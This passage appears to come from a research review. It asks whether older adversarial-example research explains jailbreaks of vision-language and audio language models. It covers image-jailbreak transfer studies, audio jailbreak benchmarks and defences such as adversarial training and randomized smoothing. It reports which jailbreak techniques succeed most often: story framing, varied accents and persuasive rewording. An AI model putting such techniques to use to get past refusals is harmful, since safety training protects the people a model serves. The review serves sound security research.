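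Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, made larger changes to the same kind of digits. At least 49 percent of the examples transferred between neural networks trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Transfer between different kinds of classifier was uneven. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87 percent of the examples made against a simple linear model, but a neural network misclassified at most 38 percent of any set. Papernot and colleagues also used their own substitute model to make examples that classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96 and 89 percent of the time.

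Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, objected that the attackers in earlier tests had controlled the training data of their targets. They moved on to photographs and five large classifiers that choose among 1,000 labels, and picked 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They altered each photograph once to cause any error and once to produce a particular wrong label. The table gives the share of altered photographs that had the intended effect on a classifier the researchers had not used to compute the alterations.

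| Photograph altered against | Any wrong label | The chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four classifiers at once | 94–100% | 11–46% |

When a classifier has 1,000 labels, an attacker who will accept any error succeeds with any of the 999 wrong ones, while an attacker who wants "ostrich" needs that specific label. Attacking four classifiers together made the chosen label transfer to another model far more often, though still in fewer than half of cases.

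The alterations were also fairly large. For photographs altered against one classifier, a typical pixel value moved by about 23 of the 255 possible steps. Changes of less than 2 steps fooled the original classifier but transferred poorly.

Liu, Chen and colleagues then sent photographs to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and labels they did not know. Of the photographs altered to make four classifiers give a chosen label, 76 percent received labels unrelated to their real content, but only 18 percent received a label that the researchers judged by eye to be close to the chosen one.

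### Fragile features that models share

Goodfellow and colleagues had given a linear explanation of transfer, in which a harmful change lines up with a model's weights and models trained for the same task learn similar weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that this did not hold for their large classifiers. The gradients of different models were nearly at right angles, so the best step against one model gave almost no guidance for attacking another. But when they mapped the area around one photograph, the regions that the models labelled correctly had almost the same outline. A change large enough to move the image out of one model's region also moved it out of the others', and further out the models gave the image different labels. This would explain why errors transfer between models but the attacker's chosen label mostly doesn't.

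*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a possible explanation for why different models have similar boundaries. It argued that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features in the data, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that people cannot interpret and small changes can destroy. In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures towards a chosen wrong class and relabelled them with that class, so that a person might see a dog mislabelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still learned to classify ordinary ones, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify real cats.

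One explanation for why attacks transfer between models is that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, so an attack on those patterns works against all of them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, gives this as the reason adversarial examples transfer between classifiers with different architectures.

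Some papers challenge this explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, since truly useful features should be enough to learn good representations from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not directly use such features. It calls these "adversarial bugs", weaknesses specific to one set of weights, and there is no obvious reason for a second network to share them.

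Older research also found that attacks do not always transfer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that two models share a significant fraction of the directions in which they are vulnerable, but the researchers also constructed cases in which no attack transfers. Mądry and colleagues found less transfer between larger networks and between networks trained against stronger attacks.

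Two vision-language models built on the same encoder share that encoder's fragile features, so an image that jailbreaks one should be more likely than usual to jailbreak the other.

### More than 40 vision-language models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of research models with different encoders, language models and training data. The team also built 18 new ones by pairing each of six language models with each of three image encoders. They could therefore check separately whether a shared encoder, a shared language model or safety training affected transfer.

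The researchers computed each image to make a model comply with a set of forbidden requests, then tested the image on requests they had held back. They called an image universal if it worked across many requests.

They used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score whether each answer was both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim, so a toxic remark or a page of nonsense did not count as a success. They also compared each score with the score for an image they had not optimised.

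| Image computed against | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Every other model | No transfer |
| Eight different models | Models outside the eight | No transfer |
| One model | Models with the same starting weights but extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| One model | A model with the same starting weights, trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |
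| A model after one pass through its training data | The same model after further passes | Partial transfer, which faded with training |
| Up to eight highly similar models | Another model of the same kind | Near the maximum score with eight, but no transfer to the two-stage model |

The first result covers 30 attacked models, and each image jailbroke the model it was made to attack. Transfer did not depend on whether the second model had the same encoder, the same language model or any safety training. Safety training also made little difference to how long the original attack took.

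The researchers next computed images to attack groups of eight models at once, because attacking several classifiers together had helped a lot in 2016. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but failed on every model outside it. Computing an image for eight models took about as many steps as computing one for a single model.

They then tested the attack under easier conditions, on models that started from identical weights and differed in one detail of their training. When that difference was extra training data, the attack remained partly effective, but its score was well below the roughly 87.5 percent it reached on the attacked model. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. After three passes, the score was about 40 percent, not far above the 30 percent the model reached without any attack.

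The attack failed completely on the two-stage model, even though that model had the same architecture and training data as the attacked one. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on classifiers, ranks transfer between networks with the same architecture but different training data as the easiest kind, so transfer to the two-stage model should have been easier still.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that transferable image jailbreaks exist. They had too little computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they could not define "highly similar" precisely. They tested transfer only between open models from 2024 or earlier, not to the commercial systems that attackers would target.

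### Why the images stayed with their models

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the way visual information enters the language model is critical for transfer, and their main evidence is the two-stage model. Its developers train the connecting layer alone before training it together with the language model, as LLaVA's did, so the layer has already changed when the language model starts to learn.

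This would explain why a shared encoder did not help. Two models with the same encoder compute the same vectors for an image, but their connecting layers convert those vectors into different visual tokens. An image optimised through one whole model may depend on that model's conversion, while an image optimised only to change the encoder's vectors would not. This is one reason the negative result is compatible with *Jailbreak in Pieces*, whose attack required no access to the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues found no statement about transfer in that paper.

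Their second explanation is that there are so many possible images that the search can find one that works on the attacked models and no others. They estimate that the text attack GCG chooses among at most 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts, while their images could take about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms. The large number of possible images would also explain why eight models took no longer to jailbreak than one.

But the number of possible images can't fully explain why attacks fail to transfer. The photographs in the classifier experiments could also take a vast number of forms, and Liu, Chen and colleagues set no explicit limit on the distance from the original, yet their untargeted examples transferred. If having so many possible images does hinder transfer, it must do so more for some attack goals than for others.

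### Wrong descriptions and forbidden answers

Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their results with the success of transfer between classifiers. The contrast is sharpest for attacks that count any error as a success, but a jailbreak is more like an attack aimed at a chosen label, because it succeeds only if the model complies with the request. Attacks aimed at a chosen label transferred from a single classifier in at most 4 percent of cases, so the older research gave little reason to expect single-model jailbreaks to transfer.

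The comparison is imperfect, because many different sentences can count as a harmful answer. It also leaves two results unexplained. Attacking four classifiers together made chosen labels transfer in 11 to 46 percent of cases, while attacking eight vision-language models together did nothing for models outside the group. And Zou and colleagues reported that GCG, which also aims at a particular kind of answer, transferred from open models to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. (Schaeffer and colleagues point to a 2024 paper by Meade, Patel and Reddy that disputes how universal such text attacks are.)

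Still, the distinction makes sense of much of the earlier evidence. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues list 18 earlier papers on attacks against vision-language models and note what each attack was meant to achieve. They found no clear information on transfer for eight of the papers. The other ten divide like this:

| Aim of the attack | Transferred | Partly, or unclear | Did not transfer |
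|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong descriptions or chosen outputs | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks or toxic text | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Among papers aimed purely at jailbreaks or toxic text, only Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) claimed full success, reporting that their images transferred from one family of models to several others. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this because Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal, so nonsense could count as a jailbreak. The paper also did not report how often the same requests succeeded without an attack. Its success rate of about 25 percent against LLaVA was close to what Schaeffer's team saw in their own models with no adversarial image. When Schaeffer's team sent LLaVA the prompt from the paper's showcase example without a picture, the answer was almost the same.

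In the "both" row, the attack that transferred comes from the study of Google's Bard by Dong and colleagues. It made Bard describe images wrongly and evaded its detectors, neither of which required the chatbot to answer a forbidden request. The attack that failed to transfer comes from *Image Hijacks* (2023) by Bailey, Ong and colleagues. The attack tested for transfer in that paper was not a jailbreak, so some attacks that don't try to overcome refusals also fail to transfer, perhaps because they also demand a specific output. Ten papers with different models and judges are not enough to establish a rule, but they contain no undisputed case of an optimised image that fully jailbroke a model it was not made for.

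### A later claim of better transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that earlier gradient-based jailbreaks transferred poorly. They attribute this to overfitting to a single surrogate model, and report that their own attack transfers much better. Overfitting is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues meant by too much freedom, and they had predicted that tighter constraints on the search might help.

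The claim therefore doesn't contradict the 2024 study, which tested the methods of its time and didn't rule out better ones. Similarly, in 2016 a new method made chosen labels transfer in appreciable numbers for the first time. But the evidence comes from the team that designed the attack, and the dispute over Niu's results shows how much measured success depends on the judge and the baseline. An independent test using Schaeffer's standard of harmful and useful answers would be stronger evidence than another high success rate.

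### What transfer implies for the two views

The negative result weakens one part of the continuity view. If fragile features in the encoder were enough to explain optimised jailbreaks, models with the same encoder should have failed together, but they did not. The claim about method still holds, since gradient search jailbroke every model that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked directly. Their images may be closer to the "adversarial bugs" of one set of weights than to the shared features that Ilyas and colleagues described. If so, they would still fit within the older research, but would not fit its best-known explanation of transfer well.

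Schaeffer and colleagues' result doesn't support the novelty view either. They found that optimised images didn't transfer between models, and that models without safety training were no quicker to attack. One would expect the opposite if the images exploited a gap in safety training that most models share. It seems more likely that the search can force a model to produce almost any text, whether or not the model was trained to refuse.

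The novelty view is stronger for typographic attacks. Attackers don't optimise these against a particular model, so the attacks can't overfit to a surrogate. If they work across many models while optimised images work only on the model they were made for, they transfer because the models can read text and follow requests, which research on classifiers does not explain.

If independent tests confirmed that optimised jailbreaks transfer strongly between models, the continuity view would regain most of the support it lost. Researchers would still need to find out why the images transfer. The images might exploit fragile features that several models have learned, as Ilyas and colleagues would predict, or they might resemble something the models can recognise, which would make them more like typographic attacks.

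### How the surveys report transfer

Jain and colleagues report transfer between models mainly under integrity attacks. They describe how Dong's images also worked on Bard and other deployed models, and how Zhao and colleagues manipulated the answers of a range of open models without access to the language model. When they discuss jailbreaks, they focus instead on universal triggers, which work across prompts, tasks or inputs, but they don't say that jailbreaks transfer less.

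A reader could easily confuse universality with transfer, especially since the survey calls universal triggers "master keys". Schaeffer's images were universal for the models the researchers attacked but failed against nearly all others. Jain and colleagues do not mention this finding when they discuss integrity attacks or jailbreaks. They do write that integrity attacks often help bring about jailbreaks, so someone who reads that alongside the reports on Bard might conclude that optimised jailbreaks transfer as well as integrity attacks do.

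The classic papers that Chen and colleagues cite for attacks through a proxy model tested whether the attacks made the target model mislabel its inputs. They are good evidence that attackers can use a proxy to cause errors in another model, but they don't show that an attack that gets past one model's refusals will also get past another's.

The older surveys distinguished more carefully between targeted and untargeted attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* repeats the finding that untargeted examples transfer easily, while targeted ones rarely produce the attacker's chosen label on another model. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large comparison of network architectures in which targeted examples did not transfer. A survey of multimodal jailbreaks could have taken this distinction from either survey, which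 would have made the results Schaeffer and colleagues got from attacking one model at a time less surprising to its readers.

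## Audio attacks under both views

Nearly all the evidence on transfer comes from images. Audio offers a second test of the two views, because researchers attacked speech-recognition programs years before language models could take audio. On the continuity view, that older research should also explain audio jailbreaks, while the novelty view holds that saying a forbidden request aloud may be enough to jailbreak a model.

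### From hidden commands to chosen transcripts

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, used black-box access to make commands that voice-controlled devices obeyed but people found hard to understand. When they knew the recogniser's internals, they made commands that listeners in a user test could not understand at all. *Subliminal Messages*, an article on engineering.com, reports that such commands, hidden in noise and played from a loudspeaker 3.5 metres away, could switch on a phone's airplane mode. People could hear the noise, so the commands do not meet the classical definition of an adversarial example.

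Carlini and Wagner (2018) did meet it in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They had white-box access to DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, and altered the waveform, the list of numbers that records a sound. At 16,000 numbers per second, a common rate for speech, a five-second clip has 80,000 numbers, so many tiny changes can add up as they do in an image. The alteration's loudest point was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording's, or about 3 percent of its amplitude, and DeepSpeech produced the chosen phrase every time.

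The best earlier attack of this kind could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded like the original, and the paper that introduced it concluded that speech was much harder to attack than images. Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech output any phrase they chose, transcribe music as speech, or output nothing when someone was speaking.

Their attack is a closer precedent for a jailbreak than the ostrich labels, because the attacker chooses the sentence the model outputs. Still, the attacker had to supply the whole sentence, whereas a jailbroken model writes most of the answer itself. DeepSpeech also had no refusals to bypass.

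The altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the waveform, and background noise can drown out such a quiet alteration. The 2016 commands were cruder and still worked when played aloud. This limit matters to someone attacking another person's device, but a user who wants to jailbreak a model can often upload the file instead.

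### Models without a transcript

Liu, Cui and colleagues describe two ways to let a language model answer speech. A developer can use a separate model to transcribe the speech first, or train a connecting layer that passes the audio encoder's vectors directly to the language model, as LLaVA does with images. The second type is called an audio language model.

When a speech recogniser transcribes the audio first, the language model receives only text. However an attacker alters the sound, the result is still text that a filter can check and the language model can refuse, so even a perfect optimised attack achieves nothing that typing could not. An audio language model, by contrast, receives the accent, the tone and any computed noise along with the words, and it need not produce a transcript at any point. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026),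 a survey devoted to these models, reports that text jailbreaks read aloud can work especially well when there is no transcript to inspect.

A developer can restore the transcript by running a recogniser alongside the model and checking the text it produces. This should catch many attacks that add noise to a spoken request, since the noise usually leaves the words intact, but it could miss a request hidden in harmless-sounding audio. Attackers can also target the recogniser, and Carlini and Wagner had already made one transcribe speech as silence. An attacker would have to fool the recogniser and jailbreak the model with the same recording, which is presumably harder than jailbreaking the model alone, but neither benchmark below tests this.

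A defense can also check the audio input or the model's answer. Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield, a classifier that checks the audio input. It cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts read aloud from 17.6 to 0.4 percent, but made almost no difference when the attacker could try many voices, accents and languages (45.8 percent without it, 44.1 with it). A filter on the answer does not need to process audio. In *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 audio language models, one such filter cut the success rate of plainly spoken requests from 21.5 to 0.4 percent.

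### Optimised sound

Feng and colleagues write that the first optimised audio jailbreaks adapted gradient-based noise from research on speech recognition. The argument for the continuity view is even simpler for audio than for images, because four of the ten open models in *JALMBench* take their encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They therefore contain part of the kind of system that the older research attacked.

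Some of the attacks that Feng and colleagues review follow that path closely. Ma and colleagues (2025) changed or suppressed the behaviour of audio language models with sounds based on ones that had already disrupted Whisper. Ziv and colleagues (2025) steered a model's answers with access only to its encoder, much as *Jailbreak in Pieces* did with images. These attacks use the older method and exploit components that the new models inherited, as the continuity view predicts.

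It is much harder to say how well optimised sound works. Feng and colleagues did not test it in their own experiments, and they did not play any attack through the air. The highest success rate in *JALMBench*, 96.2 percent, comes from the black-box version of AdvWave, in which a second language model rewrites the request over as many as 30 rounds and a speech synthesiser reads out the result. Peng and colleagues list AdvWave as "audio-originated" and describe it as adversarially optimised audio, but this version optimises the wording, so by the definition used here it is a spoken request and not an optimised attack.

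The other version of AdvWave uses gradients, and Peng and colleagues say it performed worse. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite for images, where gradient search on a continuous input easily beat the text attacks of the time. The two comparisons are not equivalent, because the rewriting in *JALMBench* used a modern language model and feedback after each round. Still, the benchmark does not show that a continuous audio input gives attackers the advantage that a continuous image input gave them in 2023.

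### Requests spoken aloud

*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning about plain speech. According to Jain and colleagues, it found that harmful questions asked aloud often succeeded, which suggested that safety in text had not carried over to audio.

*JALMBench* measured this gap directly. Peng and colleagues put 246 harmful requests to each model as text and as synthesised speech. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a jailbreak if it scored at least 4. (People who checked 180 of the verdicts almost always agreed.) On average, the models answered 17.0 percent of the typed requests and 21.5 percent of the spoken ones. Peng and colleagues examined three models in more detail:

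| Model | How sound enters the language model | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous vectors from Whisper | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous vectors from Whisper | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete audio tokens | 18.7% | 19.5% |

LLaMA-Omni accounts for most of the average gap. Without it, the average difference between text and speech across the other 11 models would be less than half a point or so. But individual models differed in both directions. VITA-1.0 was also less safe with speech, while SpeechGPT and Spirit LM seemed safer with it, which Peng and colleagues attribute to those two models' poor understanding of audio.

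The encoder cannot explain these differences, because LLaMA-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and DiVA all use the same version of Whisper, and DiVA answered only 7.7 percent of the spoken requests. The difference between LLaMA-Omni and the others must come from how its developers connected and trained the parts. This is good evidence for the novelty view for spoken requests, and it also shows that the failure is avoidable. The two commercial models, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 3.3 and 5.7 percent of the spoken requests, and both are well behind today's best models.

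Peng and colleagues conclude instead that encoding sound as discrete tokens preserves safety better than encoding it as continuous vectors. Their results table gives this little support, because Qwen2-Audio uses continuous vectors and has as small a gap as GLM-4-Voice, which uses discrete tokens. They concede that better training may close the gap for continuous designs too.

Several models in *JALMBench* require audio with every message, so Peng and colleagues sent the typed requests with a second of silence. LLaMA-Omni, one of these models, still answered only 9.6 percent of them. The silence therefore cannot have raised its rate by more than 9.6 points, whereas the blank image raised LLaVA-1.5's by 28. Irrelevant audio does not seem to weaken refusals here the way the irrelevant image did.

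Peng and colleagues also plotted the vectors from LLaMA-Omni's last layer. Typed requests formed separate groups depending on whether they were harmless, harmful or reworded to get past refusals, but spoken requests formed a single group. Wei and colleagues had found that vision-language models represent harm and then fail to refuse. LLaMA-Omni may fail earlier, by processing spoken words well enough to answer them without representing that they are harmful. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two and can hide a difference that a classifier would find, so this is more a reason to repeat Wei and colleagues' test on audio than a result in itself.

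### Wording against voice

If spoken jailbreaks come from the language model, changing the words should matter more than changing the sound. Feng and colleagues tested both kinds of change on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests in synthesised speech with no typed text. A language model judged the answers.

| What the model heard | Tries per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 1 | 7.1% |
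| The request among harmless material | 1 | 16.5% |
| An explicit jailbreak prompt | 1 | 17.6% |
| The request inside a story | 1 | 37.6% |
| The plain request with edited sound | Up to 20 | 22.3% |
| The request in varied voices, accents and languages | Up to 20 | 45.8% |

The last row has the highest success rate, but an attack there counted as successful if any of the 20 recordings worked, so it cannot be compared with the single tries above it. A fairer comparison is with the edited recordings, which also had 20 tries but succeeded half as often, so something about the variation in speech itself helps the attacker. Among single tries, the story had the highest success rate, and stories also work in typed text.

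*JALMBench* points the same way. Forty persuasive rewordings of each request, read aloud, succeeded 90.4 percent of the time, while 600 recordings of the original wording with altered speed, pitch and background noise succeeded 54.2 percent of the time. Attackers got further with a few dozen changes of wording than with hundreds of changes of sound. (The plain requests did better in *JALMBench* than in Feng's tests, 21.5 against 7.1 percent, but the models, requests and judges all differ.)

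Studies seem to disagree about how much accents affect jailbreaks. Roh and colleagues (2025) reported that changes of accent and language made jailbreaks much more successful, and Jain and colleagues cite this result and conclude that safety training generalises poorly to such changes. In *JALMBench*, accents made little difference on average. The success rate was 22.1 percent for American and British English, 23.8 for Australian, 24.5 for Indian, and 21.5 for recordings by six human speakers.

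The averages hide large effects in particular models. Spirit LM answered 27 percent of requests in the default American voice and 39 to 40 percent in the other three accents. SALMONN's rate fell from 39 percent to 19 percent with a British accent. No accent is dangerous in general, but an attacker who can try several, as Feng and colleagues allowed, will often find one that works on the model.

Accent attacks fit the novelty view better than the continuity view, since they require no gradient and leave the words unchanged. The case for the novelty view is weaker here than for plain speech, because an unfamiliar accent may also distort the encoding, in which case the older research on fragile encoders would explain part of the failure. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the model still transcribes the request correctly when it fails to refuse.

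Changing the language is different because it also changes the words, and people had already jailbroken text-only models through translation. Peng and colleagues found that language affected the success rate much more than accent did. The rate fell in some languages, and they suspect this was because the models were trained on too little data in those languages. Feng and colleagues varied language together with accent, age and emotion, so their 45.8 percent partly reflects the effect of translation.

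### Audio in the surveys

Jain and colleagues connect older and newer work most explicitly. They cite Carlini and Wagner on fragile audio encoders and call the weakness "especially consequential" once the encoder feeds a language model. This is plausible for a model that can act on what it hears, such as an assistant with access to someone's calendar, but they give no measurements to support it. Carlini and Wagner's work also explains only some of the audio jailbreaks that Jain and colleagues discuss under safety. It fits *Con Instruction*, in which Geng and colleagues optimised the audio, but it fits the work of Yang and colleagues and of Roh and colleagues less well because that work involves spoken requests, accents and languages.

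In 2024, Liu, Cui and colleagues called audio underexplored and expected its acoustic features to pose distinct problems for attackers and defenders. Jiang and colleagues treat audio and speech as separate modalities, so a spoken request counts as speech and background sound counts as audio. But an optimised recording can be both, as when Carlini and Wagner hid a sentence in music.

Feng and colleagues have the most useful scheme for the question here. They sort attacks by whether the attacker changes the words, the manner of speaking, the waveform or the model's internal representation, which separates spoken attacks from optimised ones. They also say that the optimised attacks originated in speech recognition, but they cite neither *Hidden Voice Commands* nor *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They do cite Mądry and colleagues, for a defence that trains an audio model on attacks against it.

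## Whether the old lessons about defences and testing apply

Feng and colleagues take adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues. It is one of the few defences for image classifiers that have held up under attack. Most of the others that researchers re-examined failed, and researchers learned from those failures how to test a defence. A survey that leaves this work out can still describe attacks accurately, but its readers will be less able to judge claims that a new defence stops them.

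### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker searches within the perturbation budget for the change that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the weights θ to keep that worst loss small on average (E) over the training pictures. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of pictures, updates the weights using the altered pictures and repeats, so the network always trains on attacks against its current weights.

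The strength of the attack used in adversarial training matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and measured how many photographs it classified correctly. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

| Network trained on | Unaltered photographs | Single-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
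| Single-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on single-step attacks was almost perfectly accurate against them but got nothing right against the stronger attack. It did better on photographs altered by the single-step attack than on unaltered ones, probably because it had learned to recognise traces of that attack. A developer who tested only with the single-step attack would have thought the defence worked.

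Training on projected gradient descent gave real resistance, but the network lost eight points on ordinary photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a loss is unavoidable for some tasks. In their example, one feature of the input agrees with the correct label 95 percent of the time, and no small change can alter it. Many other features are each weakly related to the label but together identify it almost perfectly. Small changes to all of these weaker features can make them point to the wrong label.

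A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not it is attacked. To do better on ordinary inputs, it has to rely on the weak features, which an attacker can manipulate. If its error rate on ordinary inputs is e and the sturdy feature is right with probability p, its accuracy under attack is at most e · p / (1 − p). With p at 95 percent, a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19 percent accurate under attack.

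The example proves that the trade-off can occur, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, found that the classes in common image datasets are further apart than the usual perturbation budgets, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. On that account, the trade-off comes from the training methods.

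### Making the encoder robust

If vision-language models inherit weaknesses from their encoders, a developer might repair the encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robust CLIP*, the most direct use of adversarial training in the newer field. They retrained CLIP's image encoder with this objective:

min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one. The attacker looks for the change to a picture that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean picture, and training reduces that distance. The formula uses no labels, so any collection of pictures will do. Because the new encoder gives nearly the same vectors as the old one for clean pictures, it can replace CLIP inside a finished model. Jiang and colleagues cover the method in one sentence, which mentions this advantage.

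Schlarmann and colleagues trained versions with budgets of 2 and 4 brightness levels and put them into LLaVA and another open model. They reported that a third party could no longer steer the models with subtly altered pictures, but that the models performed somewhat worse on clean ones. Liu, Cui and colleagues later built on the idea with Sim-CLIP, which trains the encoder to keep the encodings of clean and altered pictures pointing in the same direction. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, extended it by using adversarial training from the start, for both the encoder and the later visual training of the language model. They reported that robustness improved on earlier work by about 30 percent in captioning and 20 percent in answering questions about pictures.

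None of this stops a request written legibly in the image. Enlarging the perturbation budget to cover black letters on a white page would not help, because the page is itself a clean image. With δ at zero, the formula trains the new encoder to represent the page just as CLIP did, and CLIP could read text. More effective training therefore better preserves the reading ability that a typographic attack needs.

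A robust encoder may force a malicious user to make larger changes to an image, but that user has no need to keep the changes small. Robust CLIP mainly protects honest users who receive images from someone else. Jain and colleagues similarly expect adversarial training to help most against integrity attacks, and only partly against failures that begin in the encoder and end elsewhere.

A developer could apply the same two-level training to refusals. Liu, Cui and colleagues give the usual objective for safety training with pictures, which raises the probability of a safe answer to each malicious input in a dataset. Unlike the formula of Mądry and colleagues, it has no inner search, because the malicious inputs stay the same as the model changes. Chen and colleagues describe a method for text-only models, developed by Deng and colleagues, that includes such a search. Deng and colleagues generate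 attack prompts, train the model to refuse them, find the ones that still work, use those as examples for generating new prompts, and repeat the process. Chen and colleagues list this method among several kinds of fine-tuning and do not mention that it resembles adversarial training.

### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training gives good test results but no proof. The random smoothing of Cohen and colleagues does give one. Their method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability at least p, then no change smaller than

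R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. With σ at 0.25 and p at 98 percent, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.05 and R about 0.51.

The proof relies on the overlap between two sets of noisy copies, one made from the original picture and one from the altered picture. When the alteration is small, the two sets contain nearly the same pictures, so a label that is the most common by a clear margin in one set must also be the most common in the other. This holds for every alteration of that size, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet.

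On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues' classifier got 67 percent of photographs right without any attack. They could guarantee a correct answer against changes of size less than 0.5 for 49 percent. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ordinary input picture, alters each value by only a third of a brightness level. Turning a single value from white to black is a change of size 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover the addition of even one clearly printed letter.

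The method also requires labels that can be counted as votes. Two written answers are seldom identical, so a developer would first have to reduce each answer to "refused" or "complied". Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each photograph, which is practical for a classifier but hardly for a model that writes a paragraph for each copy. Jain and colleagues list newer versions that certify the encoders of vision-language models, where both difficulties are less serious.

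Two defences for text-only models in Chen and colleagues' survey use several altered versions of a prompt. Robey and colleagues randomly change characters in several copies of the prompt and combine the model's responses to them. Kumar and colleagues remove tokens from the prompt one at a time, run a safety filter on every shortened version, and flag the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

The second method has a guarantee that Chen and colleagues do not mention. If an attacker adds a computed suffix to a forbidden request, one of the shortened versions is the bare request, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the request alone. The method also raises more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts and its errors are independent, checking 20 versions of a harmless prompt raises the false-alarm rate to 18 percent. The versions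 resemble one another, so the actual increase would be smaller. The guarantee does not extend to images, because computed noise can be spread over every pixel, and no short list of partial pictures is certain to include one without noise.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Adaptive evaluation tests a defence against an attacker who knows how it works, because a defence that works only while nobody has studied it could stop working at any time.

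Carlini and Wagner made an early case for such tests in a second paper from 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all with attacks that took the detector into account.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted for 2018 and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These stopped the usual attacks, but small changes to an image could still fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, did not rely on obfuscated gradients and kept its claimed robustness.

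By 2020, researchers who proposed defences usually tried to evaluate them adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen such defences from leading conferences and defeated them all. They selected defences partly for being instructive, so the result does not measure how often defences fail in general. But it shows that an adaptive test by a defence's own inventors is weak evidence that the defence works. A team that hopes its defence works has little reason to look for stronger attacks once its own have failed.

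Combining weak defences did not reliably help either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) defeated three combinations with adaptive attacks. One was feature squeezing, which simplifies an input in several ways, such as reducing its colour depth, and raises an alarm if the classifier's answer changes. Jain and colleagues present feature squeezing as a representative input defence, and their warning about attackers who adapt to input filters applies to it. Liu, Cui and colleagues recommend future research on hybrid defences that combine several techniques, but do not warn about adaptive attackers.

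The idea behind feature squeezing is also still in use. CIDER, described in Liu, Cui and colleagues' survey, removes noise from a picture and checks whether its similarity to the text has changed. JailGuard alters an input in many ways and checks whether the model's answers diverge. Neither is identical to the older method, and comparing whole answers may be harder to fool than comparing labels. Given the history, both should still be tested against attackers who look for inputs that survive the alterations.

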